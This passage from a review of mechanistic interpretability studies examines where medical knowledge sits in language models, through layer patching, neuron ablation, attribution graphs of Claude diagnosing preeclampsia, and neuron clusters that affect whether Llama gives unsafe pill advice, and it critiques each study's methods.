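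They also trained linear probes to distinguish two pairs of opposite classes, such as adrenergic alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists. Probes on the sum of all the tokens in the name were nearly perfect even before the first layer, while probes on single tokens did much worse. The researchers take this to mean that the embeddings already contain the drug classes' meaning, spread over several tokens. But each probe only had to separate two fixed phrases. Before the first layer, the embeddings of a phrase add up to the same vector in every prompt, so a probe could also separate "red car" from "blue car" perfectly, even if the embeddings encoded nothing about cars. Probes on single tokens would do worse because the two phrases share words such as "adrenergic".

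### Medical jargon in the same model

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) also studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but found the most important parts in its later layers. They compared it with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned (trained further) on medical text, using two tests based on notes from patients' records. In the first, the model chooses the correct definition of a term such as "hydromyelia" from five options. In the second, it decides whether a term is jargon in its context, as "tears" is when it refers to damaged muscle.

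| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraMedical | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Identifying jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

Medical fine-tuning didn't help on either test, though the difference on the first is within the margin of error. On the second, UltraMedical alone was wrong in 368 cases, and in 367 of them it had labeled an ordinary term as jargon.

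The labels may have caused some of these mistakes. The "ordinary" terms came from the same dataset as the jargon, in which medical experts had marked every term as hard for people with little education. Keng and Sun relabelled a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to an everyday one in Wiktionary. But the prompt defines jargon as words a layperson is unlikely to understand, which is close to the experts' criterion.

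To find the parts responsible, the researchers applied direct logit attribution to each attention head and MLP layer, then calculated how often each one would choose the right answer alone. For definitions, the most accurate parts were in layers 17 to 31. The top four were the same in both models: three attention heads, in layers 17, 26 and 31, and the MLP in layer 29. For identifying jargon, fewer parts stood out.

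The rankings of the two models' parts were also similar, with a weighted rank correlation of 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for identifying jargon. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed how strongly the model relies on certain parts more than which parts it uses. When the researchers gave less weight to the parts that favour calling a term jargon, UltraMedical caught up with the general model.

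They also tested parts they had identified using medical terms on jargon from materials science, a useful control that the knowledge maps lack. Some of the parts worked there too, which suggests that they respond to technical language in general.

### Why the studies point to different layers

Khwaja and colleagues identified early layers and Keng and Sun identified late ones in the same model, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. Their methods, however, measure different stages of answering a question. Patching the name of a drug class shows where the model takes in that name, while direct logit attribution shows which parts contribute directly to the answer. An early layer that recognises "vasoconstrictor" and passes the information to later layers would have a large effect in the patching test but score close to zero in direct logit attribution, because it adds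 almost nothing directly to the logits.

Both results could therefore be correct. The model might recognise the class name in layer 5, carry the information to the end of the prompt in layer 15 and favour an answer in layer 29. The knowledge that ergotamine is a vasoconstrictor could depend on any or all of these steps. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not show that the model works this way.

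The effect of a patch also depends on its token position. The class name appears several tokens before the model's answer, and Khwaja and colleagues found large effects at both positions. A method that gives each layer one score, as the knowledge maps do, combines effects from different positions.

The location may also depend on the type of information. According to Khwaja and colleagues, Ahsan and colleagues found in 2025 that medical models represent a patient's gender mostly in the middle MLP layers, while race is more spread out. A researcher who wants to change a model's medical knowledge can't assume that one group of layers holds all of it.

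### Neurons that are active on medical papers

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, ablated individual neurons. They used general and medical versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and recorded each neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of papers from PubMed Central. They then set the most active neurons to zero and tested the models on medical benchmarks:

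| Neurons ablated | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 20% |
| Top 5% | 62.6% |
| All | 93% |

The researchers conclude that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information. But they chose neurons that were active on medical papers without checking whether those neurons were less active on other text. The invented medicine neuron from the earlier examples had an average activation of 1.91 on a medical corpus. A neuron with an activation of 3 on every token of every text would rank above it, and might be essential for producing any sentence.

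The researchers report no ablations of random neurons for comparison and no tests of the ablated models on non-medical tasks, so the falls in performance could reflect general damage to the model. They also set very active neurons to zero, which could have caused some of the damage by passing misleading values to later layers, a problem known as spoofing.

The falls are relative to the model's original accuracy. If a model answers 72% of questions correctly, a 20% fall leaves it at 58%, and a 62.6% fall leaves it at 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing between four options. A 93% fall would leave it at 5%, which is so far below guessing that the model has probably stopped giving usable answers.

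Another of Tanwar and colleagues' experiments shows how easily this can happen. They calculated how medical fine-tuning had changed the weights of Llama 3 and subtracted the change from the fine-tuned model. This should restore the original Llama 3, which scored 69% on ten medical benchmarks, but the resulting model scored only 25%, probably because the researchers prompted it as they had prompted the fine-tuned model. Only 55% of its answers were in a valid format, compared with 95% for the original. A very low score can therefore result from the wrong prompt rather than lost knowledge.

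Their comparisons of the models before and after fine-tuning are more informative. On medical papers, the medical models had about the same proportion of active neurons as the original models, although the researchers had expected more. The active neurons in each layer were mostly the same, and the weights were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.997. This agrees with Keng and Sun's finding that fine-tuning leaves the important parts in much the same places.

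The researchers also report that fine-tuning adds new directions mainly to the neurons' read vectors, while changes to the write vectors stay within directions the model already used. The shape of the matrices partly explains this contrast. By the researchers' definitions, the directions in one of Llama's read matrices can cover at most 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions, or 29%, while those in a write matrix can cover all 4,096 dimensions. An arbitrary change would therefore look mostly new in a read matrix and familiar in a write matrix. The pattern was similar in models fine-tuned on code and mathematics, so it isn't specific to medicine.

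### Neurons that one medical exam depends on

In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) chose neurons by their effect on the answers. They studied four general models and six medical versions of them, all with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question, they measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the wrong options.

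They then "crushed" one neuron at a time. This keeps the sign of every number in the neuron's write vector $w$ but replaces its size with the average size:

$$\hat{w} = \text{sign}(w) \cdot \text{mean}(|w|)$$

A vector of (4, −1, 1), for example, becomes (2, −2, 2). The neuron still writes about as much to the residual stream, but it no longer favours some coordinates over others. A neuron's empirical margin sensitivity, or EMS, is the average fall in the margin:

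$$\text{EMS} = \text{average of } (M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{crushed}})$$

EMS is positive when the detailed pattern of the write vector shifts the model toward the right answer, and negative when it shifts the model away from that answer.

Testing every neuron like this would take too long, since one model has more than 660,000. The researchers first used gradients to pick 256 candidates in each layer, then crushed them on questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They kept the neurons whose EMS on new MedQA questions was more than two standard deviations above the average for random neurons, and called these "anchors". The medical models had between 38 and 66 each. The researchers estimate that at most 18% to 27% of the anchors, depending on the model, could have been selected by chance.

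To find out whether the anchors matter for accuracy, they replaced the activations of all a model's anchors with averages. They tested the six medical models on MedQA and on two other medical benchmarks that they hadn't used to find the anchors. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA asks about biomedical research. The last two columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points:

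| Model | MedQA before | MedQA after | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 62.1% | 47.9% | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| BioMed-L3 | 73.3% | 60.8% | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| AlphaMed-8B | 71.3% | 42.9% | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Meditron | 60.4% | 47.1% | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 69.6% | 57.5% | −5.0 | −0.4 |
| AFM-OpenMed | 50.8% | 44.6% | +1.6 | −0.4 |

AlphaMed-8B has about 459,000 neurons. Ablating 64 of them lowered its MedQA score by 28 points but did not lower its MedMCQA score, although both tests consist of four-option medical questions. If these neurons held general medical knowledge, the model should have done worse on both. They may instead help the model recall particular facts that MedQA tests, or handle the way MedQA presents its questions.

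The researchers did not ablate random sets of neurons in this test. The other two benchmarks partly make up for that, because serious general damage would have lowered those scores too. The researchers did use random neurons as a comparison for the margins, and found that crushing an anchor in MedGemma lowered the MedQA margin by 0.0335 on average, compared with 0.0007 for a random neuron. But the random neurons came from all layers and did not match the anchors in layer or weight size.

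This ablation can't show whether the model uses these neurons to recognise medical text, because the averages come from medical benchmarks. There was also no non-medical benchmark, so the anchors could matter just as much for a law exam.

The anchors' positions provide little evidence that medical knowledge is concentrated in either early or late layers. In each of the six models, their average position was between 44% and 61% of the way through the network. Anchors spread evenly across the layers would also average near the middle, and the researchers started with the same number of candidates from every layer.

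In MedGemma and BioMed-L3, crushing the anchors raised the average PubMedQA margin on questions the model already answered correctly. Developers had fine-tuned these two models only on example answers, whereas three of the other four had some reinforcement learning. The anchors with a clearly negative EMS on PubMedQA were also 2 to 3 layers deeper, on average, than the other anchors in the same model. But ablating the whole set did not improve accuracy on PubMedQA, so there is no evidence that these neurons cause wrong answers. Shreyas and colleagues note that the models differ in their training data and other details, so the study can't show that the type of training is responsible.

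### Units that respond to a doctor's role

Developers sometimes tell a model to answer as a medical student, a resident or an expert doctor. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters use different parts of the network for these roles. The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state, not MLP neurons.

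For each role, Liang and colleagues compared the model's activations with and without the role prompt. They took the four layers that changed most and, in each, zeroed the 5% of coordinates that changed most. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on MedQA by 5.1 points for the resident, 6.0 for the medical student and 4.6 for the Chinese doctor. Zeroing the medical student's coordinates while the model played a resident, or the reverse, made no significant difference. The role prompts themselves barely changed accuracy on MedQA or MedMCQA. They conclude that the roles change the model's style but not how it reasons about medicine.

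The ablation is weak evidence for this, because the method may have selected mostly the same coordinates for every role. It ranks coordinates by the absolute size of the change, which favours those with large values. If Qwen has a few coordinates with extreme values, as the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied does, almost any change of prompt could rank them highest, and ablating them would do similar damage in every role.

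The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a table of results for different settings, the researchers don't identify the model. They report that its MedQA score fell 46 points when they ablated 5% of the coordinates in four layers, about nine times the fall they report for the 32-billion-parameter model with the same settings.

### What is known about smaller models

None of these interventions involved a model with fewer than a billion parameters. The smallest was AlphaMed-3B, which Shreyas and colleagues used as an extra check on the depth of the anchors. Khwaja and colleagues tested BioGPT, a smaller and older model trained on biomedical papers, on their drug-class questions, but they patched only the two Llama-based models. BioGPT answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

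BioGPT's score shows a practical difficulty with these experiments. They measure how much an intervention reduces correct answers, so they need a model that gets most answers right to begin with. Gurnee and colleagues described a neuron in GPT-2 that responds to medical text, but this does not show that the model's knowledge of any medical fact depends on that neuron. To test that in GPT-2 or Pythia, researchers would have to either find medical facts that the model reliably gets right or replace exam questions with a measure of how well it predicts the next word in medical text.

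## What have circuit graphs shown about medical reasoning and advice?

Removing layers or neurons can show that a model needs them to answer medical questions, but it doesn't reveal the steps that lead to an answer. Two teams have tried to trace those steps with graphs, though neither studied a small model. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a patient's symptoms to a follow-up question. Researchers at Stanford and Transluce, a research organisation, looked for the neurons that affect whether Llama 3.1 8B gives dangerous advice about pills.

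### Building a transcoder attribution graph

Anthropic's graphs consist of learned features instead of neurons. It explains the method in *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper that shares its title with the blog post on Dunefsky and colleagues' work. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^{\ell}$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

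$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model" that is only a rough copy of the original. Anthropic tested a 10-million-feature replacement for an 18-layer research model on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of them.

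To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding the difference between each real MLP output and the imitated one. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values they had in the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute it differently.

With those values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum, as it was for the medicine neuron. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

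$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ combines every direct route between the two, through the residual stream and the attention heads. The nodes are features, token embeddings, logits and errors. An error node stands for a correction to the transcoder's output. It has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, because the method cannot explain where the error came from.

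About 100 features are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The researchers therefore keep only the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the chosen output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers sort related features into groups by hand. None of the automatic clustering methods they tried produced all the groups they needed.

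The graph describes a copy of the model, so the researchers test it on the original. They suppress a group of features, often by setting each to a negative multiple of its normal activation, and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

Changes in other features are weaker evidence than changes in the model's answer. During a test, the researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, apart from the change they are making. Features within that range are bound to respond as the graph predicts, because nothing else can affect them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who applied the method to Claude in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore put most weight on the answer.

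### Why attention is missing

Like the split of head A by source word, the graph takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. In *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt has supplied the "N". The word "National" has almost no influence on the answer in the graph, but the researchers suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention.

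In a medical prompt, a graph could show that information about a patient's blood pressure reached the last token, but not why an attention head attended to the blood pressure rather than her headache. The researchers keep the attention weights fixed in both the graph and the tests, so neither would show whether suppressing a feature would normally make a head attend to a different symptom.

The graphs in *ADAG*, the Llama study, have a similar gap because RelP also holds the attention weights fixed. *ADAG* mentions 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues on tracing attention, but does not apply it to neurons.

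### A diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They asked Claude which one other symptom to check for.

The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model represented it before answering.

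They used a transcoder with 30 million features and found three stages in the graph:

| Stage | Groups of features |
|---|---|
| The patient | Pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure, abnormal liver tests |
| Possible diagnoses | Preeclampsia, and disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts |
| What to ask about | Further signs of preeclampsia, including visual problems and protein in the urine |

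The pregnancy features contributed most to the preeclampsia features, and the blood pressure features contributed the second most. The other details contributed much less. The graph also linked the preeclampsia features to the signs the model suggested checking.

As with the medicine neuron, the size of a contribution doesn't show what would happen without it. Suppose the pregnancy features add 2.0 to the input of a preeclampsia feature, the blood-pressure features add 1.2 and everything else adds 0.8. If the preeclampsia feature's threshold is 1.5, removing the pregnancy features leaves an input of 2.0, so it stays active. Removing the blood-pressure features too lowers the input to 0.8, and the feature switches off. To find out which details the diagnosis depends on, researchers would have to change the case itself, for example by giving the patient normal blood pressure.

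The main test suppressed the preeclampsia features. This switched off the features for the signs of preeclampsia and changed the model's top answer to decreased appetite. Decreased appetite is a common symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, the other diagnosis in the graph.

The change of answer is good evidence that the preeclampsia features affected the original answer, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such a sensible alternative. The researchers had also chosen their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the result.

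It is less clear that the model switched to its second diagnosis. Decreased appetite also accompanies nausea, which the prompt mentions, so the new answer might not depend on the gallbladder features. Suppressing both groups of features together would help settle this.

The label "preeclampsia" also covers several kinds of feature. Some are most active on the word itself, some on symptoms of the condition, and others on any discussion of it. A feature that responds to the symptoms might be closer to a summary of the case than to a diagnosis.

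After answering, Claude gave preeclampsia as its reason, so a reader of the full response would have learned the diagnosis without a graph. The graph adds evidence that the diagnosis influenced the answer and was not just an explanation the model produced afterwards.

### Three more patients

Lindsey and colleagues also describe graphs for three similar prompts:

| Patient | Suggested question | Main features behind it |
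|---|---|---|
| Woman of 35 with an unusually severe headache that began at the gym | Neck stiffness | Sudden headache and bleeding around the brain |
| Woman of 24 with headache, fever, confusion and a stiff neck | Rash | Meningitis |
| Man of 45 with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles | Chest pain | Heart failure and acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) |

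In the first case, meningitis features were also active, although meningitis was not particularly likely. In the third case, the heart-failure features received input from features for swollen ankles and breathlessness, as a doctor might expect. But the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms.

Asking about chest pain is useful in the third case because it helps distinguish the two conditions. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was in each, or whether it chose the question because acute coronary syndrome is life-threatening. They describe no suppression tests for these three patients, so the graphs are hypotheses about how the model works.

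### How far the Claude result goes

Lindsey and colleagues stress that the preeclampsia case is simple, with textbook symptoms and one clear candidate diagnosis. Real cases often involve ambiguous symptoms and several reasonable next steps. They call their analysis a single, brief case study that does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without human experts.

The three-stage diagram also leaves out many active features, including some with no obvious connection to the diagnosis. The researchers think the model uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some more medically sound than others. A graph can therefore contain a sensible path from symptoms to diagnosis even when other paths influence the answer.

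Across all subjects, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They do not give a separate figure for medical prompts. The published examples are the successes, and the researchers say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. We therefore can't estimate from the four patient cases how often Claude reaches an answer through a recognisable diagnosis.

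### Grouping neurons automatically

*ADAG*, published in April 2026, automates the grouping that Anthropic's researchers did by hand. Its graphs use MLP neurons, scored with RelP, instead of transcoder features. The aim is to group neurons that respond to the same parts of a prompt and have the same effect on the answer.

For each neuron and prompt, the program calculates two lists. One gives each input token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each likely next token. It then compares every pair of neurons. If $I$ is the similarity of their inputs and $O$ is the similarity of their outputs, their overall similarity is the harmonic mean

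$$S = \frac{2IO}{I + O}$$

with negative similarities set to zero. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give them 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions score zero. The program averages these scores over the prompts and uses them to sort the neurons into clusters, but the researchers choose the number of clusters. Language models then describe each cluster.

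The researchers first checked the method on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Setting a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 53%. They also compared automatic descriptions with an expert's, using groups that people had made for this question. The automatic descriptions were about as accurate on what activates a group and more accurate on the group's effect on the output, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65.

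Addition was harder. For 18 + 24, neither switching off nor doubling any single cluster changed the model's top answer. The graph may have split the computation between clusters that can partly replace one another.

### Harmful advice in Llama

The medical experiment used prompts in which a user asks which pill to take, from a 2025 study by Chowdhury and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking one without checking what it is. The study had tested more than 150 versions of the prompt, and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%.

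*ADAG* traced a graph for each version, starting from the last token before the model's reply. It sorted the neurons from all these graphs into 20 clusters, which together contain 417 of Llama's about 459,000 neurons.

They then tested each cluster on the original prompt by multiplying the activations of its neurons by 0 or by 2 at every token position. They generated 50 answers in each condition, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was coherent.

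Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues reported 5.5% for the same prompt, but they used a different judge, so only comparisons within the new experiment are meaningful. The table shows six of the 20 clusters. The correlation is between each cluster's contribution and the rate of harmful answers across versions of the prompt.

| Cluster | Neurons | Correlation | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
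|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| C9 | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| C16 | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| C8 | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| C10 | 22 | +0.56 | 28% | 66% |
| C5 | 17 | +0.74 | 46% | 42% |

C3 and C9 have the clearest effects. C3 is active on the word "pills" and seems to make the model more cautious, while C9 seems to make it less cautious. For both clusters, the correlation across prompts agrees with the direct test. However, switching off C3 also increased the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so it did more than remove a warning.

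Switching off cluster C16 eliminated harmful answers, but the researchers think the cluster mainly helps the model follow instructions, so it may have little to do with medicine. They also describe it inconsistently, as "urgent medication reminders" in one place and "medical pronouns" in another.

Other labels are misleading too. The model gave no harmful answers when C8, labelled "medication safety deflection", was switched off. This should have made the model less safe, because C8 contributed more on versions of the prompt with fewer harmful answers. Doubling C10, labelled "safety refusal trigger", raised the rate of harmful answers to 66%.

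A correlation across prompts isn't enough either. C5 has the strongest correlation of any cluster, but the harmful rate was almost the same whether the researchers switched it off or doubled it.

The smaller effects in the experiment are unreliable. With 50 answers, the 28% harmful rate without steering has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. For ten of the 20 clusters, the harmful rate rose both when the researchers switched the cluster off and when they doubled it. The 28% may have been low by chance, or almost any disturbance may make harmful answers more likely. Neither explanation easily accounts for C3 and C9, where one change raised the rate by about 60 points and the opposite change lowered it.

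These interventions used only one version of the prompt, so they do not show whether C3 would make Llama more cautious about chest pain, for example. They also reveal little about Llama's medical knowledge, since a model needs to know very little about drugs to tell someone to read the label. The experiment is better evidence about when Llama gives a warning than about how it reasons medically.

### Sparse autoencoders and medical text

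Sparse autoencoders can list the medical concepts that seem to be active in a model, but they don't trace how one leads to another. In a viewpoint article, *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) suggest that doctors could use such lists to look for mistakes. For example, if a model recommended an unsafe drug, the list might reveal that it had ignored an allergy. The article reports no experiment.

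They warn that two doctors may label the same feature differently. Suppose a feature responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a blood protein that indicates heart damage). One doctor might call it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". The Claude graph has the same problem. If someone had labelled some of its features "high blood pressure in pregnancy" instead of "preeclampsia", the graph would have looked less like a diagnosis.

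Metzger and colleagues also point out that a recommendation can be wrong or unsafe even when its features are sensible. They propose that several hospitals share the labelling and record disagreements instead of just taking a majority vote.

*Explanations that Transfer* reports an experiment on medical search. The researchers studied models that turn a question or a document into a single vector, rather than models that write answers. They trained sparse autoencoders on those vectors, and the search system ranks documents by how closely their features match the question's.

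Because the search uses the features directly, it is possible to see how much each one contributed to a ranking. One question asks how kidney stones affect quality of life. The table shows the four features that best explain why a relevant passage ranked first and an irrelevant one sixth:

| Feature | Question | Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 |
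| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.000 |

Multiplying each passage's values by the question's and adding the products gives 0.59 for the relevant passage and 0.42 for the irrelevant one, ignoring any further scaling. The kidney-stones feature is more active on the relevant passage, which calls the condition "urolithiasis", than on the irrelevant one, which uses the words "kidney stones". This suggests that the feature responds to more than the exact phrase, although the relevant passage also mentions "stone episodes".

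The features can also help explain failures. For a question about monitoring newborns who take retinoids, a passage with the answer ranked only 23rd. A less useful passage ranked higher, partly because it matched the features for laboratory tests, retinoids and monitoring. Of the four features shown, only "infant health" favoured the passage with the answer.

The researchers trained the autoencoders on one medical collection, tested them on five others, and report that the descriptions of the features also held beyond the training collection. Two of the five test collections consist mostly of biomedical papers, like the training collection. The other three use questions from an online forum, with web pages and medical Wikipedia articles as the documents. None consists of pat
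ient records, where abbreviations and incomplete sentences could activate the features differently.

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, ran a related test on a model that classifies people as having Alzheimer's disease or not. They trained a sparse autoencoder on data from one group of people and used it on another without retraining. They measured whether the importance scores were stable, but not whether a feature's description still fit. Without further training, the classifier was right only 55% of the time on the second group, so a stable explanation could still explain a poor prediction.

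### Making such graphs for small models

Researchers can already build similar graphs for small open models. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder method works on GPT-2 small, and Patel and colleagues used transcoder graphs of Gemma 2 2B. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, a library for finding circuits of learned features. Anthropic has published its graph viewer's code and advice on training cross-layer transcoders. Anthropic also notes that researchers can use MLP neurons as the nodes and keep most of the other steps.

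*ADAG*, whose code is also public, traced 10,000 addition prompts in Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs, so computing power should not be a serious obstacle for GPT-2 or Pythia. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses these tools on medical prompts in a model with fewer than a billion parameters.

A small model may not have an intermediate step like Claude's preeclampsia features. GPT-2, for example, might go directly from words like "fever" and "rash" to words that often follow them. Lindsey and colleagues found that features shared between languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, and they suggest that such general features are linked to a model's ability. The Llama result is even less likely to carry over to GPT-2 and Pythia, because they were not trained to give users cautious advice.

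The tests could still be useful. If a graph of GPT-2 contained features for two possible illnesses, researchers could suppress the stronger group and check whether the model's prediction shifted towards the other illness. *ADAG*'s clustering would suit the medicine neuron because it keeps the model's own neurons as nodes. It could find other neurons that respond to the same words and favour the same predictions. Researchers could then ablate those neurons together with the medicine neuron to test for redundancy.

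*ADAG* also measured how far back in the text a neuron's input comes from. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. If GPT-2 is similar, a researcher who reads only the few words before "injured" could miss the earlier sentence that made the medicine neuron fire.

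## What can a circuit not show about how a domain is processed?

Suppose a researcher used these tools on GPT-2 small and found a circuit through the medicine neuron that passed every ablation test. It would be tempting to announce that we now know how GPT-2 processes medicine. That goes well beyond the evidence, because it runs together four claims that need different support:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
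|---|---|
| The neuron responds to medical text | Higher activation on medical text than on matched controls, in several corpora |
| The neuron affects an answer | A change in the answer when researchers ablate or patch the neuron, but not when they do the same to similar neurons |
| A circuit explains one task | Good faithfulness and completeness on new prompts, tests of each connection, and a comparison with rival circuits |
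| The model processes medicine in a certain way | Separate circuits for many medical tasks, evidence that their shared parts do the same job in each, and non-medical tasks as a control |

A neuron can be active on nearly all medical text without affecting any answer, and even when it does affect an answer, the steps in between may be unknown. For the real medicine neuron in GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues' evidence supports only the claim in the top row.

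### One task or a whole domain?

Medicine involves many different tasks. A student might have to recall which hormone lowers blood sugar, diagnose a patient with a fever and a stiff neck, define "hydromyelia", or work out a dose. At 15 mg per kilogram, the dose for a 20-kilogram child is 300 mg. The same multiplication gives the price of 20 tickets at 15 dollars each, so a "dosing circuit" might consist mostly of parts that do arithmetic, which would reveal little about how the model recognises an illness.

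Two tests of similar knowledge can depend on different neurons. When Shreyas and colleagues ablated 64 neurons in AlphaMed-8B, its score fell by 28 points on one medical exam but not at all on another.

Finding the same parts in several medical circuits would not show that those parts are specific to medicine. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-2 medium, in which a circuit for sentences about Mary and John shared about 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for questions about coloured objects. The two tasks have different subjects, but both involve picking a word out of the prompt, and the shared heads probably help with that. Heads that appear in both a diagnosis circuit and a dosing circuit could be just as general, so researchers would need to check whether they also appear in circuits for law or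 cookery.

### When the wording changes

A circuit may also depend on the kind of sentence researchers used to find it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit supposedly finds all the names, discards any repeated ones, and outputs the one that remains.

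Adding "Mary was happy" in the middle breaks this procedure, because now both names are repeated. But GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time. Nainani and colleagues measured the logit difference between the two names in the full model and in the circuit, then searched for a new circuit for each longer prompt:

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
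|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better on the longer prompts than the model it was meant to explain, although it should have failed on them. It did better because the test ablates every path outside the circuit. The circuit contains a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but none from the second "Mary". Ablation therefore stops information about the repeated "Mary" from reaching those heads, and the circuit always suppresses "John". In the full model, several of the heads attend to both repeated names about equally.

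The new circuits reuse all 26 nodes and 110 edges of the original and add ten edges for each extra "Mary". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This fairly describes its parts, but the three-step explanation did not generalise, and the new circuits reproduce only 77% to 79% of the model's preference. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear, though one head tends to favour whichever name came first.

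The same could easily happen with medicine. If every prompt used to find a circuit mentions only one disease, the circuit may have no path from a second disease. For a prompt about a patient with both diabetes and asthma, the usual ablation would then hide one of them, and the circuit might look more decisive than the full model.

Some neurons also seem to work across very different formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama 3 8B the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked neurons in the later layers separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. Ablating these shared neurons badly damaged the model's arithmetic, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

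They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit, and that failures come from different activations within it. But a simple probe can read the answer from the residual stream in most of these layers, so copying activations from a successful run may just copy the answer. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share neurons for producing a number, but weaker evidence that the model works out the sum in the same way each time, because the researchers did not change the attention heads or earlier layers. They cite 2025 work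 by Mamidanna and colleagues, who found that a set of attention connections sufficient for plain sums fails on word problems and code.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

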